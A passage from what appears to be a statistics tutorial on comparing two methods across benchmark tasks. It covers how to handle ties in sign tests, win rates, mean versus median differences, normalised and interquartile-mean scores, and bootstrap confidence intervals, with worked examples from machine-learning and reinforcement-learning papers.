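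The argument against dropping ties is that they are evidence for the null hypothesis that the two methods perform the same, which is why Demšar splits them between the methods. The University of Minnesota's *General Instructions*, a set of course notes, gives the extreme example of adding a million tied pairs to a data set with p = 0.00046. If the analyst drops the ties, p is still 0.00046, although the two treatments now give the same result almost every time.

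Dey and colleagues think that most applications concern the median difference, and that ties should then count. In their example, a drug raised heart rate in 15 patients, lowered it in 3 and left it unchanged in 2. The usual sign test gives p = 0.0075 however many patients are unchanged. Their test of the median gives p = 0.022 with the 2 unchanged patients, 0.067 with 4 and 0.57 with 12. B has a positive median difference only if it wins more than half of all tasks, with ties counted in the total. An earlier test of the median that they also describe gives p = 0.11 for the 14 tasks. H-InceptionTime won on fewer than half of its 108 data sets, so its median gain over InceptionTime is exactly zero.

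The trinomial test of Bian and colleagues keeps the ties in another way. It compares the net number of wins, W − L, with the variation expected by chance given the observed share of ties. They simulated samples of ten pairs in which, on average, half the pairs tied, 40% were wins and 10% were losses. The trinomial test detected the difference in 31% of samples and the sign test in 19%. Part of this advantage arises because the sign test is extremely conservative in samples this small. When there was no difference, the sign test gave a false positive in only 1.3% of samples, well below the permitted 5%. In the 14-task example, a two-sided version of the trinomial test gives p = 0.028. The same count of 10/2/2 can therefore give p-values from 0.028 to 0.11.

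The cause of a tie also matters. Dey and colleagues mention an AIDS drug trial in which some patients began with an antigen level of zero, so their levels could only stay the same or rise. The tie on mushroom is similar, because B could not have won. The tie on lung cancer is better evidence that tuning made no difference, because both versions scored 0.583, which left plenty of room for improvement.

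Reporting wins, ties and losses separately lets readers choose the rule for handling ties that suits their question. They can calculate all of these p-values from 10/2/2, but not from "11 of 14", which leaves out the number of ties. Anyone who also reports a p-value has to choose a rule, preferably before seeing the scores. Dropping the ties is a sensible default for testing whether B wins more often than it loses, but the result does not support the claim that B is better on most tasks, as the H-InceptionTime count shows. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs its own rule for zero differences, which a later section covers.

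### Tie margins

Some analysts also count any difference smaller than a chosen margin as a tie, because a gain of 0.002 doesn't matter in practice. The choice of margin can change the result considerably. The table shows the 14-task example with different margins. When the number of ties is odd, the calculation drops one and splits the rest evenly between the two methods, as Demšar recommends.

| Margin | Wins/ties/losses | p, ties dropped | p, ties split |
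|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10/2/2 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| 0.006 | 9/4/1 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| 0.009 | 7/7/0 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| 0.010 | 6/8/0 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 5/9/0 | 0.063 | 0.27 |

With ties dropped, a margin of 0.009 gives the smallest p-value because it removes both losses but only three of the ten wins. It also makes B appear never to lose. An analyst who had already seen the differences could pick this margin, and readers of the published count could not tell. Researchers should therefore fix the margin beforehand on grounds unrelated to the results, such as the smallest gain that would matter to a user. A later section develops this idea as the region of practical equivalence. Researchers should also report the count without a margin.

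Using a margin also loses one of the main advantages of counting, which is that differences on different tasks don't have to be comparable. A gain of 0.01 in AUC is a tenth of the possible improvement if A scores 0.90, but only a fortieth if A scores 0.60.

### Win rates and an exact interval

A win rate reduces the count to one number, so the treatment of ties has to be part of its definition. Two formulas are common:

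ties as zero: win rate = W/N

ties as half: win rate = (W + T/2)/N

The alternative is to drop the ties and use W/(W + L).

| Comparison | Ties as zero | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 with m tuned (10/2/2) | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| H-InceptionTime (51/21/36) | 47% | 57% | 59% |

If ties count as zero, the two methods' win rates add up to less than 100% when there are ties, so a method can win more often than it loses with a rate below 50%. For example, H-InceptionTime's win rate is 47% and InceptionTime's is 33%. If ties count as half, the two rates always add up to 100%, and 50% means equal numbers of wins and losses. Shchur and colleagues count ties as half, and Yu and colleagues count them as zero.

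When a benchmark has many systems, both teams also average each system's win rate over all its rivals, and the treatment of ties can change the resulting ranking. On FML-bench-Lite, CAR leads with 75.0%, two systems share second place with 58.3%, and The AI Scientist-v2, a system for automating research, follows with 56.2%. The AI Scientist-v2 has three ties and the two systems in second place have none, so counting each tie as half a win would raise it to 59.4% and put it second. Shchur and colleagues note that the average also changes whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark.

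An exact interval for a win rate comes from the same binomial distribution as the sign test. For w wins in n tasks, the 95% interval runs from p₁ to p₂, where

P(w or more wins, if the true rate is p₁) = 0.025

P(w or fewer wins, if the true rate is p₂) = 0.025

A computer solves both equations directly. For 10 wins in 12 untied tasks, the interval is 52% to 98%. It excludes 50%, consistent with p = 0.039, but is compatible with winning anywhere from just over half of tasks to nearly all of them. H-InceptionTime's 51 wins in 87 untied data sets give an interval of about 48% to 69%.

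If ties count as zero, 10 wins in 14 tasks give an interval from 42% to 92%. This interval is valid for the probability that B wins a task outright, but comparing it with 50% does not show which method is ahead, because ties lower both methods' win rates. If ties count as half a win, treating the result as 11 wins in 14 gives an interval from 49% to 95%. This interval is approximate and tends to be too wide, because scores that include halves vary less than scores of only 0 and 1. Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap over tasks for this kind of win rate.

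### Counting only significant wins

Some researchers test the difference on each task separately and count only the significant ones. Between 4% and 16% of the conference papers that Demšar surveyed did this, depending on the year. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) did it more recently to evaluate *B-CARE*, their method for finding likely mistakes by language models that judge whether a text supports or opposes something. They compared B-CARE with 13 other methods in 12 settings (four data sets with each of three models) and computed a 95% bootstrap interval for each of the 156 differences in AUC. They counted a win or a loss only if the interval excluded zero. By this rule, 122 differences were wins, 11 were losses and 23 were neither.

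The usual reason for counting only significant wins is that lucky wins should not count. Demšar replies that a significance test cannot separate lucky wins from real ones, since a p-value is not the probability that a win was luck. Suppose one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 independent data sets, but never significantly. The count of significant wins is zero, even though the chance of such a one-sided result would be only about 1 in 10³⁰⁰ if the algorithms were equally good.

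In the *B-CARE* results, the main difference between B-CARE and one rival is that the rival's checking model sees the prediction it is checking. B-CARE had the higher AUC in all 12 settings, but only seven of the differences were significant. The other five count as "neither", although B-CARE was ahead in all of them. Even so, 12 wins out of 12 overstates the evidence, because the settings come from only four data sets. If each data set counts once, a two-sided sign test on four wins out of four gives p = 0.125.

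The number of significant wins also depends on the size of the test sets. Suppose B is 2 points more accurate than A, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. With 500 items, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and the win is not significant. With 5,000 items, it is about 0.45 points, and the same gain is highly significant.

A win total summed over several rivals depends on which rivals the researchers chose. B-CARE beat both Label Entropy and Variation Ratio in all 12 settings. Those two rivals have the same AUC to three decimals in every setting, so 24 of B-CARE's 122 wins are 12 results counted twice. Against Predictive Entropy, which has one of the highest average AUCs among the rivals, B-CARE had four significant wins, four significant losses and four differences that were not significant. Sabbaghan and Caragea call their win counts descriptive because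 the settings are not independent.

Such a table is still useful for finding the tasks on which the evidence is strong, especially evidence of harm. If there were no real differences, we would expect about four significant wins and four significant losses by chance in 156 comparisons. The even split against Predictive Entropy suggests that the better method depends on the data set and model, which an average over the settings would hide. The 23 differences that were neither significant wins nor significant losses are undecided rather than tied, and Sabbaghan and Caragea warn against reading them as evidence that the methods perform equally well. A full count of wins, ties and losses with the significant results marked keeps this information without discarding the other results.

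## Summarising the size of the difference: why mean and median can disagree

A count of 10/2/2 leaves out how much B gained on the ten tasks it won. The two usual summaries of size are the mean difference and the median difference. In Demšar's data the mean is 0.0155 and the median is 0.008, about half as much. Sorting the 14 differences, in thousandths of AUC, shows why:

−8, −5, 0, 0, +5, +6, +7, +9, +17, +21, +22, +33, +47, +63

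With an even number of tasks, the median lies halfway between the two middle values, +7 and +9. Tuning m gained less than 0.008 on half of the tasks and more on the other half. The mean is larger because the differences are skewed, with the largest gains much bigger than the largest losses. Three tasks (lymphography, rheum and cmc) account for about two thirds of the total gain.

The mean depends on how large those three gains are, but the median does not. Method A scored 0.775 on lymphography, so B could have gained at most 0.225 there. A gain of that size would have raised the mean to 0.027 and left the median at 0.008.

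### Ten tasks with one collapse

The mean and median have the same sign in the C4.5 data, but their signs can differ, as in the second running example. This example is invented and unrelated to the earlier table of ten tasks with five runs. B scores 1 percentage point higher than A on eight tasks, the same on one, and 20 points lower on the last.

mean difference = (8 × 1 + 0 − 20)/10 = −1.2

median difference = +1

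wins/ties/losses = 8/1/1

All three numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on what the user is going to do.

Someone who runs all ten tasks equally often needs the mean, because it is the total gain divided by the number of tasks. Suppose the scores are success rates and a company runs each task 1,000 times a month. B succeeds 80 more times in total on the eight tasks it improves and 200 fewer times on the task where it collapses, a net loss of 120 successes in 10,000 runs. If some tasks run more often than others, the company needs a mean weighted by how often each task runs. B has more successes overall if the bad task makes up less than about 4% of all runs and the other nine share the rest equally.

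Someone with a single task that they expect to resemble these ten can use the median to forecast that B will probably gain 1 point. That alone is not a reason to choose B. If gains and losses of equal size matter equally, the choice should depend on the expected result, which is still −1.2 points for a task drawn at random. Choosing by the median or the win count makes sense when the size of the difference matters little, as in a contest where the higher score wins by any margin.

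Someone who needs to avoid a collapse on any task should look at the worst difference, −20, and at B's actual score on that task, since a fall from 95 to 75 may be tolerable where a fall from 60 to 40 is not. Ten tasks give only limited evidence that a method doesn't collapse, because one that collapses on 5% of all tasks has a 60% chance of showing no collapse in ten.

Some benchmarks use a score that penalises poor results in any one category. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how language models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean, 3/(1/x + 1/y + 1/z), which a single low value pulls down sharply. For category scores of 90, 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54 (the paper prints 50.6). However, switching to the arithmetic mean hardly changed the ranking of the 26 models tested, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995. A harmonic mean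 changes a ranking substantially only if some of the models have very uneven scores.

### The median difference is not the difference of the medians

Many papers print one average per method and leave the subtraction to the reader. For means this is harmless, because

mean of (b − a) = mean of b − mean of a

The mean AUC in the 14-task example is 0.8049 for A and 0.8204 for B. Subtracting gives 0.0155, which is also the mean of the per-task differences, and the two always match. The difference between the medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose A scores 50, 60 and 90 on three tasks, and B scores 55, 58 and 91. The median score falls from 60 for A to 58 for B, but the per-task differences (B minus A) are +5, −2 and +1, with a median of +1.

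In the C4.5 data, the median AUC is 0.8285 for A and 0.863 for B. The difference of the medians is therefore 0.0345, more than four times the median difference. When the tasks are ranked by AUC, the middle two are lymphography and ionosphere for both methods. The difference of the medians is therefore the average of the gains on those two tasks, 0.063 and 0.006, and the lymphography gain is the largest in the table.

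In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared their method of that name with several others, including TD7, on five tasks of controlling a simulated body. These are reinforcement learning methods, which learn to act by trial and error. The medians in this comparison give the wrong direction for the difference between methods.

| Task | TD7 | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,181 | 7,871 |
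| HalfCheetah | 17,723 | 16,742 |
| Hopper | 1,612 | 2,856 |
| Humanoid | 4,400 | 9,938 |
| Walker2d | 2,742 | 6,077 |

NASDAQ is ahead on four of the five tasks, so the median paired difference favours it under any scaling of the tasks. But after the researchers normalised each task by a reference method's scores, TD7 had the higher median score (1.30 against 1.26) and NASDAQ had the higher mean (1.79 against 1.16). TD7 can have the higher median despite winning only one task if that task lies near the middle of the normalised scores.

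A paper that reports a median should state whether it is the median of the scores or of the paired differences. When comparing two methods, the median paired difference is usually the better choice, because the difference of the medians ignores which scores belong to the same task.

### Is a point worth the same on every task?

Both summaries assume that differences on separate tasks are measured on a common scale, since the mean adds them and the median ranks them. Demšar quotes a doubt raised by Webb in 2000 about whether error rates from different domains are comparable, and concludes that if they are not, their average is meaningless. Demšar allows an exception for related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. Demšar also objects that an average lets one excellent result make up for generally poor ones, although some users may want that.

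A common remedy is to compare errors by their ratio, so that raising accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as halving the errors. Ratios multiply, so the usual average for them is the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of N ratios. The arithmetic mean of ratios gives contradictory results. Suppose A makes 10 errors on one task and 20 on another, and B makes 20 and 10. B's errors relative to A's are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse. A's errors relative to B's are 0.5 and 2, so A also looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

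The skill score in *fev-bench*, the set of 100 forecasting tasks, works this way. For B compared with A it is

skill = 1 − exp[(1/N) × sum of log(error of B / error of A)]

which is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task can't dominate.

Changing the scale can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose B raises accuracy from 98% to 99% on one task and lowers it from 60% to 57% on another.

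| Scale | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, difference in points | +1 | −3 | −1 | A |
| Accuracy, ratio B/A | 1.010 | 0.950 | 0.980 | A |
| Error, ratio B/A | 0.500 | 1.075 | 0.733 | B |

B has a skill score of 27% on the error scale but is worse than A on either accuracy scale. Demšar considers the geometric mean of doubtful use because it is only an ordinary average of logarithms. It is, but the table shows that taking logarithms of errors can change which method looks better. The choice of measure should depend on how much the errors matter. If every error matters equally and the two tasks have the same number of items, the difference in points is the right measure, because B makes more errors in total. The error ratio suits someone who thinks that halving a small error rate is as hard, or as valuable, as halving a large one.

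For C4.5 the sign is the same on both scales. Tuning m reduced the shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − AUC, by 18% in the geometric mean over 13 tasks. The mushroom task is excluded because both shortfalls are zero and the ratio is undefined. But the largest improvement is now on wine, where the shortfall nearly halved, and lymphography falls from first to fifth in the ranking of tasks.

### Normalised scores

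Video games need some rescaling because their points have nothing in common. The usual method sets random play to 0 and a human player to 1:

normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

The random score cancels in a paired difference, so normalising just divides each difference by the gap between human and random play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for Atari games. The gap is 12 points in Boxing and 34,827.5 in Battle Zone. If B gains 6 points in Boxing and loses 3,500 in Battle Zone, the raw differences average −1,747. The normalised differences are +0.5 and −0.1, which average +0.2.

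Normalising scores removes their arbitrary units but makes them depend on an arbitrary reference. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agent LBC averages 11,236% of the performance of a human with two hours of play. Measured against human world records, with extreme values capped, it averages 76.67%. When the reference player did badly at a game, the divisor is small, so that game gets a large weight in the average. An agent that scores 100 in Boxing has a normalised score of 8.3, while one that scores 1,000 in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571, has a normalised score of 0.014.

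### Ranks and win rates as a way out

Benchmarks whose tasks use incompatible metrics sometimes ignore the size of differences. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) scores some image tasks by how well predicted regions overlap the true ones and others by reconstruction error. It then ranks the models within each task and averages the ranks. With only two methods, the average rank gives no more information than the win count. If ties count as half a win, B's average rank is 2 minus its win rate, or 1.15 in the ten-task example, and the 20-point loss counts the same as any other loss.

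In *fev-bench*, win rate and skill score rank two simple forecasting methods in opposite orders. AutoETS fits a statistical model to each series, and Seasonal Naive repeats the values from the previous season. AutoETS has the higher average win rate against all rivals, 33.0% to 19.6%. But its skill score, which uses Seasonal Naive as the baseline, is −26.8%, so its geometric mean error is about 27% higher than Seasonal Naive's. These figures are for forecasts that include a range of likely values. For single-value forecasts, AutoETS has a skill score of 2.3%, so the negative score comes from how it estimates the range.

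A few tasks with very large errors could account for this result. One task at the limit of 100 times the baseline's error raises the geometric mean over 100 tasks by 4.7%, and about five would produce the whole deficit even if AutoETS matched the baseline on every other task. A user who checks every forecast and can discard the absurd ones may still prefer AutoETS, but the baseline would be safer for an automatic system.

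Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, recount that HELM, a widely used suite of benchmarks for large language models, began with the mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 a new version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score. Its developers said they switched because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table and can change with tiny differences in score. When only two methods are compared, there are no other models to affect the win rate, but tiny differences in score still can.

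A report can also include both kinds of summary. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, uses a skill score for the size of the improvement and an average rank for its consistency. As a check, its developers replaced the area under the precision-recall curve with AUC on 13 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The order by average rank stayed the same, but the order by skill score changed a little, and individual skill scores moved by up to 8.45 points. The size of an improvement is more informative than a rank, but it depends more on the metric.

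### The interquartile mean

These problems are acute for Atari games because normalised scores vary so much between games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers were summarising these scores. On a benchmark of 55 games, two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean over 55 games, which is nearly the mean of 1 that an agent would get by playing every game at human level.

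Researchers had often used the median to avoid this, but an agent could score zero on almost half of the games without changing its median. The median is also biased when each game's score is an average of only a few noisy runs. Suppose an agent's true scores on three games are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. If noise moves each of the last two scores up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the measured median is the lower of the two. It is 0.6 when both go up and 0.4 in the other three cases, which averages 0.45. If the true scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the same noise on the two lower scores gives an average median of 0.55.

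Agarwal and colleagues measured this bias on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play each, by running each of five algorithms 100 times. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the value with 100 runs, while SPR's average lead over another algorithm, DrQ(ε), was only 0.08. The direction and size of the bias varied between algorithms, so subtracting one median from another doesn't cancel it.

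They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). To compute it, they pool the scores from all runs of all games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. The IQM is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, uses more of the data than the median, and has much narrower confidence intervals than the median when there are few runs.

The same calculation works on paired differences. A quarter of the 14 C4.5 tasks is 3.5, which we round down to 3. Dropping the three smallest and three largest differences leaves eight, with an average of 0.0109.

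| Summary of the paired differences | C4.5, 14 tasks (AUC) | Invented, 10 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.0155 | −1.2 |
| Interquartile mean | +0.0109 | +1 |
| Median | +0.008 | +1 |
| Worst task | −0.008 | −20 |
| Wins/ties/losses | 10/2/2 | 8/1/1 |

As with medians, the order of the steps matters. Taking the IQM of each method's AUCs and then subtracting gives 0.0191, which differs from the IQM of the differences because trimming removes different tasks from the two columns and from the list of differences.

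The IQM's robustness has a drawback in the ten-task column, where it discards the 20-point loss just as it would discard a freak result. Trimming is easier to defend when an extreme value comes from how the scores are scaled. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* gives this reason for using the IQM on Atari 100k, where agents easily reach very high normalised scores in Breakout, Boxing and Krull.

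*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) introduces MeanQ-BBF and compares it with a rival method, Scaled BBF. MeanQ-BBF had a 34% higher IQM and won on 19 of the 26 games, so it is ahead on both measures.

Trimming the bottom quarter is harder to justify, because it removes the games that are hardest for agents. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested their agent Wayfarer on ten games chosen for their difficulty, and report that it made its largest gains in those that need long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In a broad collection of games, a small improvement on a near-zero score in the hardest ones could fall entirely within the discarded quarter.

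Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. For normalised scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0 and a target of 1, the shortfalls are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the gap is 0.43. Raising the 3.0 to 50 leaves the gap unchanged, but any improvement on a game below the target reduces it. The measure suits a user who only needs to reach the target.

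### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the whole distribution instead of one number. For every threshold t, it plots the share of scores above t:

profile(t) = (number of scores above t) / (total number of scores)

A higher curve is better. The curve crosses 50% at the median, and if no score is negative, the area under it equals the mean. The IQM depends only on the part of the curve between 25% and 75%.

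For the C4.5 data, four thresholds give an idea of the two curves.

| AUC above | A: tasks out of 14 | B: tasks out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 5 |

B's curve is level with A's or above it everywhere except between 0.591 and 0.599 and between 0.931 and 0.936. If B's curve were never below A's, B's mean, median and IQM would all be at least as high as A's, and the choice between those summaries could not change the winner.

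On Atari the curves often cross, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithms' ranking then depended on the metric. On the 55 games, IQN reached normalised scores of 2 and above more often than Rainbow, but Rainbow did better at lower thresholds. Newer algorithms tended to do well on the median and IQM but less well on the optimality gap, apparently because they were weaker on the games where agents were still below human level.

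Discarding the pairing is a serious weakness of score profiles when comparing two methods. If A scores 40 and 60 on two tasks and B scores 60 and 40, their profiles are identical, even though the methods differ by 20 points on each task. A profile of the paired differences keeps the pairing. In the ten-task example, B's difference is above −20 on 90% of tasks, above 0 on 80% and above 1 on none. The collapse appears as a long flat stretch between −20 and 0.

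### A mean and a median that favour different methods

Reinforcement learning researchers now commonly report several summaries together, which can reveal a conflict that no single summary would show. Liu and colleagues also ran NASDAQ on Atari 100k, comparing it with other methods including SPR.

| Normalised score, 26 games | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
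| SPR | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

NASDAQ's mean is 43% higher, SPR's median is 24% higher, and the IQMs are almost equal. This suggests that NASDAQ's higher mean comes from very high scores on a minority of games. Because each median summarises one method's scores, comparing the medians doesn't show which method is ahead on the typical game.

The contrast is even sharper in one of the tests where Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method. Training the agent to predict the next image in addition to playing raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.86, while the median stayed at 0.16. The IQM rose from 0.23 to 0.36, so the gain was not confined to one or two extreme games. A reader would have concluded that the extra training did nothing if given only the median, or that it more than doubled performance across all the games if given only the mean.

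## Putting a bootstrap interval on the difference

The standard error of a mean difference has a simple formula, but medians, interquartile means and skill scores have no equally simple one. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, produces an interval for any of these summaries by the same procedure. It uses the observed tasks as a stand-in for the population they came from, draws new sets of tasks from them, and records how much the summary varies across those sets.

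### The procedure

A 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the difference between two methods on N tasks takes five steps:

1. List the paired difference, B − A, for each task.
2. Draw N tasks at random from the list with replacement, so that some tasks come up several times and others not at all. This is one resample.
3. Compute the summary (mean, median, win rate or another) of the differences in the resample.
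4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and sort the results.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 results is the bootstrap standard error.

Each draw picks a task with both its scores, which keeps them paired. In Demšar's data, one resample might include lymphography three times and omit rheum, and on average a resample omits about five of the 14 tasks. The bootstrap standard error of the mean gain is 0.0052. Resampling A's and B's scores separately would lose the pairing and give a standard error of 0.058.

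A normal approximation, 0.0155 ± 1.96 × 0.0052, gives an interval from 0.005 to 0.026, close to the t interval of 0.004 to 0.027. The percentiles of the resampled means are about 0.006 and 0.026. Both are slightly higher than the limits of the normal interval because a few large gains skew the resampled means to the right.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. It takes about 15,000 to be 95% sure that the reported 2.5th percentile lies between the true 2.25th and 2.75th percentiles of the bootstrap distribution. With 1,000, that range widens to about the 1.5th to the 3.5th.

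This matters most when the summary can take only a few values. For the median gain in the C4.5 data, the percentile interval runs from 0.0025 to 0.022. But 2.4% of all possible resamples have a median at or very near zero, so with 10,000 random resamples the lower end would fall there instead in about one analysis in four. Hesterberg advises using more resamples in borderline cases like this, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on the random number generator. More resamples reduce only the error from random resampling, because they are all drawn from the same 14 differences.

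The percentile interval also doesn't depend on the scale. The skill score, for example, comes from an average of logarithms of error ratios. An analyst can find the percentile interval for that average, convert its two ends into skill scores, and get the same interval as from bootstrapping the skill score directly. The t interval does depend on the scale, so an analyst could change the conclusion by choosing a different scale. In one of Hesterberg's examples, people with high blood pressure were about 2.1 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease as people with low blood pressure. An interval based on the standard error of this ratio runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The same calculation on the logarithm of the ratio gives about 1.3 to 3.5 after conversion, which excludes 1.

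### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong check

Many papers print an interval beside each method's average and leave readers to check whether the two overlap. In the C4.5 data, the 95% t intervals for the mean AUC are 0.71 to 0.90 for A and 0.73 to 0.91 for B. These overlap almost completely, but the interval for the difference excludes zero because pairing removes the variation in difficulty between data sets.

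The overlap check misleads even when the two averages are independent. Suppose both have the same standard error s, and their 95% intervals just touch. The averages are then 3.92s apart, while the standard error of their difference is √2 × s. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.006. So when intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

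Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference when two methods' intervals overlap. Shchur and colleagues go further and report intervals only for comparisons between two models, because an interval for one model's average does not account for how the models' errors vary together. They bootstrap the 100 tasks of *fev-bench* by drawing whole rows of the error table, so each resampled task includes every model's error.

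The mistake still occurs in work that is otherwise careful about uncertainty. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces DigiWorld, a benchmark on which language models operate 15 mobile apps. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores with broadly overlapping intervals, and the researchers conclude that the difference is not statistically meaningful. They may be right, but the overlap can't settle it. Both models attempted the same scenarios, so an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

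### One bad task in ten

The second running example has eight differences of +1, one of 0 and one of −20. The percentile interval for the mean runs from −5.4 to +1.0. This interval depends almost entirely on how often the task with the −20 difference appears in a resample.

| Times the bad task comes up | Share of resamples | Typical mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | +0.9 |
| 1 | 39% | −1.2 |
| 2 | 19% | −3.3 |
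| 3 | 6% | −5.4 |
| 4 or more | 1% | −7.5 or lower |

The 2.5th percentile falls among the resamples that contain the bad task three times. The upper end is exactly +1.0 because 11% of resamples consist only of +1s, and no resample can have a higher mean.

The interval for the median is +0.5 to +1.0. The median of ten draws falls below +1 only if at least five of them are the zero task or the bad task, which happens in 3% of resamples. This is compatible with the interval for the mean, because B very probably gains a point on the typical task, but its average effect could be anything from a small gain to a heavy loss.

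Even −5.4 is probably too optimistic as a lower end. The mean depends on how common collapses are among all such tasks, and with one collapse in ten tasks, the exact binomial interval for that share is 0.25% to 44.5%. If every collapse costs 20 points and all other tasks gain 0.9 on average, as they do here, the true mean could lie between about −8.4 and +0.8. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the percentile interval does not extend low enough. The t interval, −5.9 to +3.5, is no better, because its lower end is only slightly lower and its upper end is far above any gain that B achieved.

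### Why the interval is too narrow with few tasks

The percentile interval for the mean is too narrow for two reasons, which Hesterberg explains in detail. One is that resamples vary around the observed mean, and the observed differences lie closer to that mean than to the true one. The usual standard deviation corrects for this by dividing by N − 1, but resampling in effect divides by N, which makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N).

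The other reason is that the percentile interval reaches only about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors to each side, without the larger multiplier that the t interval uses when tasks are few (2.26 for ten). For roughly symmetric differences,

width of percentile interval / width of t interval ≈ √((N − 1)/N) × 1.96/t

where t is the multiplier for N tasks. The table gives the result, with the coverage that follows if the differences have a normal distribution. Its last column belongs to a remedy described below.

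| Tasks | Width compared with t interval | Coverage | Percentiles that correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% | 0.10 and 99.90 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 0.86 and 99.14 |
| 14 | 87% | 92% | 1.25 and 98.75 |
| 20 | 91% | 93% | 1.59 and 98.41 |
| 30 | 94% | 94% | 1.88 and 98.12 |

Actual coverage is a little lower still, because chance asymmetry in a small sample shifts the ends of the interval. With five tasks, an interval labelled 95% misses the true mean about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

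Hesterberg says that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and that this is backward. In simulations with the exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the t interval was more accurate than the bootstrap percentile interval for samples of up to about 34 values. For larger samples, the percentile interval was more accurate because it partly adapts to the skew.

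Neither the percentile interval nor the t interval adjusts enough when the differences have a long tail on one side. An accurate interval must extend further towards that tail than the resampled means do, because the sample may contain too few extreme values. Hesterberg calculated how many values each method needs before the rate at which it misses the true mean on each side is within 10% of the intended 2.5%. For an exponential distribution, the percentile interval needs about 2,400 values and the t interval nearly 5,000. No ordinary benchmark has that many tasks, so both ends of an interval for skewed differences are approximate.

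### Wider and better-shaped intervals

The simplest remedy is the expanded percentile interval, which keeps the same resamples and reads off more extreme percentiles. Hesterberg chooses them so that the interval would match the t interval if the resampled means followed a normal curve. The lower one is

Φ(−t × √(N/(N − 1)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. For the ten-task example it is the 0.86th percentile, and the interval widens from −5.4 to +1.0 to −7.4 to +1.0. In the simulations with skewed data, the expanded interval was better than the t interval from seven values upwards, though it remained poor with five.

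Two other remedies change the resampling. An analyst can draw N − 1 tasks each time instead of N, or use Hesterberg's "bootknife", which leaves out one task at random and then draws N from the rest. Both correct the standard error of the mean, but they don't supply the larger multiplier.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, corrects for skew instead. It also uses different percentiles, which depend on two numbers calculated from the data. One is the share of resampled results that fall below the observed summary. The other, the acceleration, measures skew and is calculated by leaving out each task in turn and recomputing the summary. For the mean gain in the C4.5 data, these corrections replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 4th and 99th, so the interval moves towards the large gains.

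BCa adds only N calculations, one with each task left out, so it takes almost no extra computing time. However, it doesn't correct for intervals that are too narrow, and it is a bad choice for medians. In the ten-task example, the median of the remaining nine differences is +1 whichever task is left out, so the acceleration is zero divided by zero and the interval is undefined.

The bootstrap-t interval drops the assumption that the t statistic follows the published t distribution and estimates its real distribution from the resamples. For each resample it computes

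t* = (summary of resample − observed summary) / standard error in resample

and then takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these values, q₁ and q₂. With S as the standard error in the original data, the interval runs from the observed summary minus q₂ × S to the observed summary minus q₁ × S. The upper percentile sets the lower end, and vice versa. This was the most accurate of the intervals Hesterberg simulated. For the exponential distribution it needed only about 100 values to meet the standard for which the percentile interval needed 2,400.

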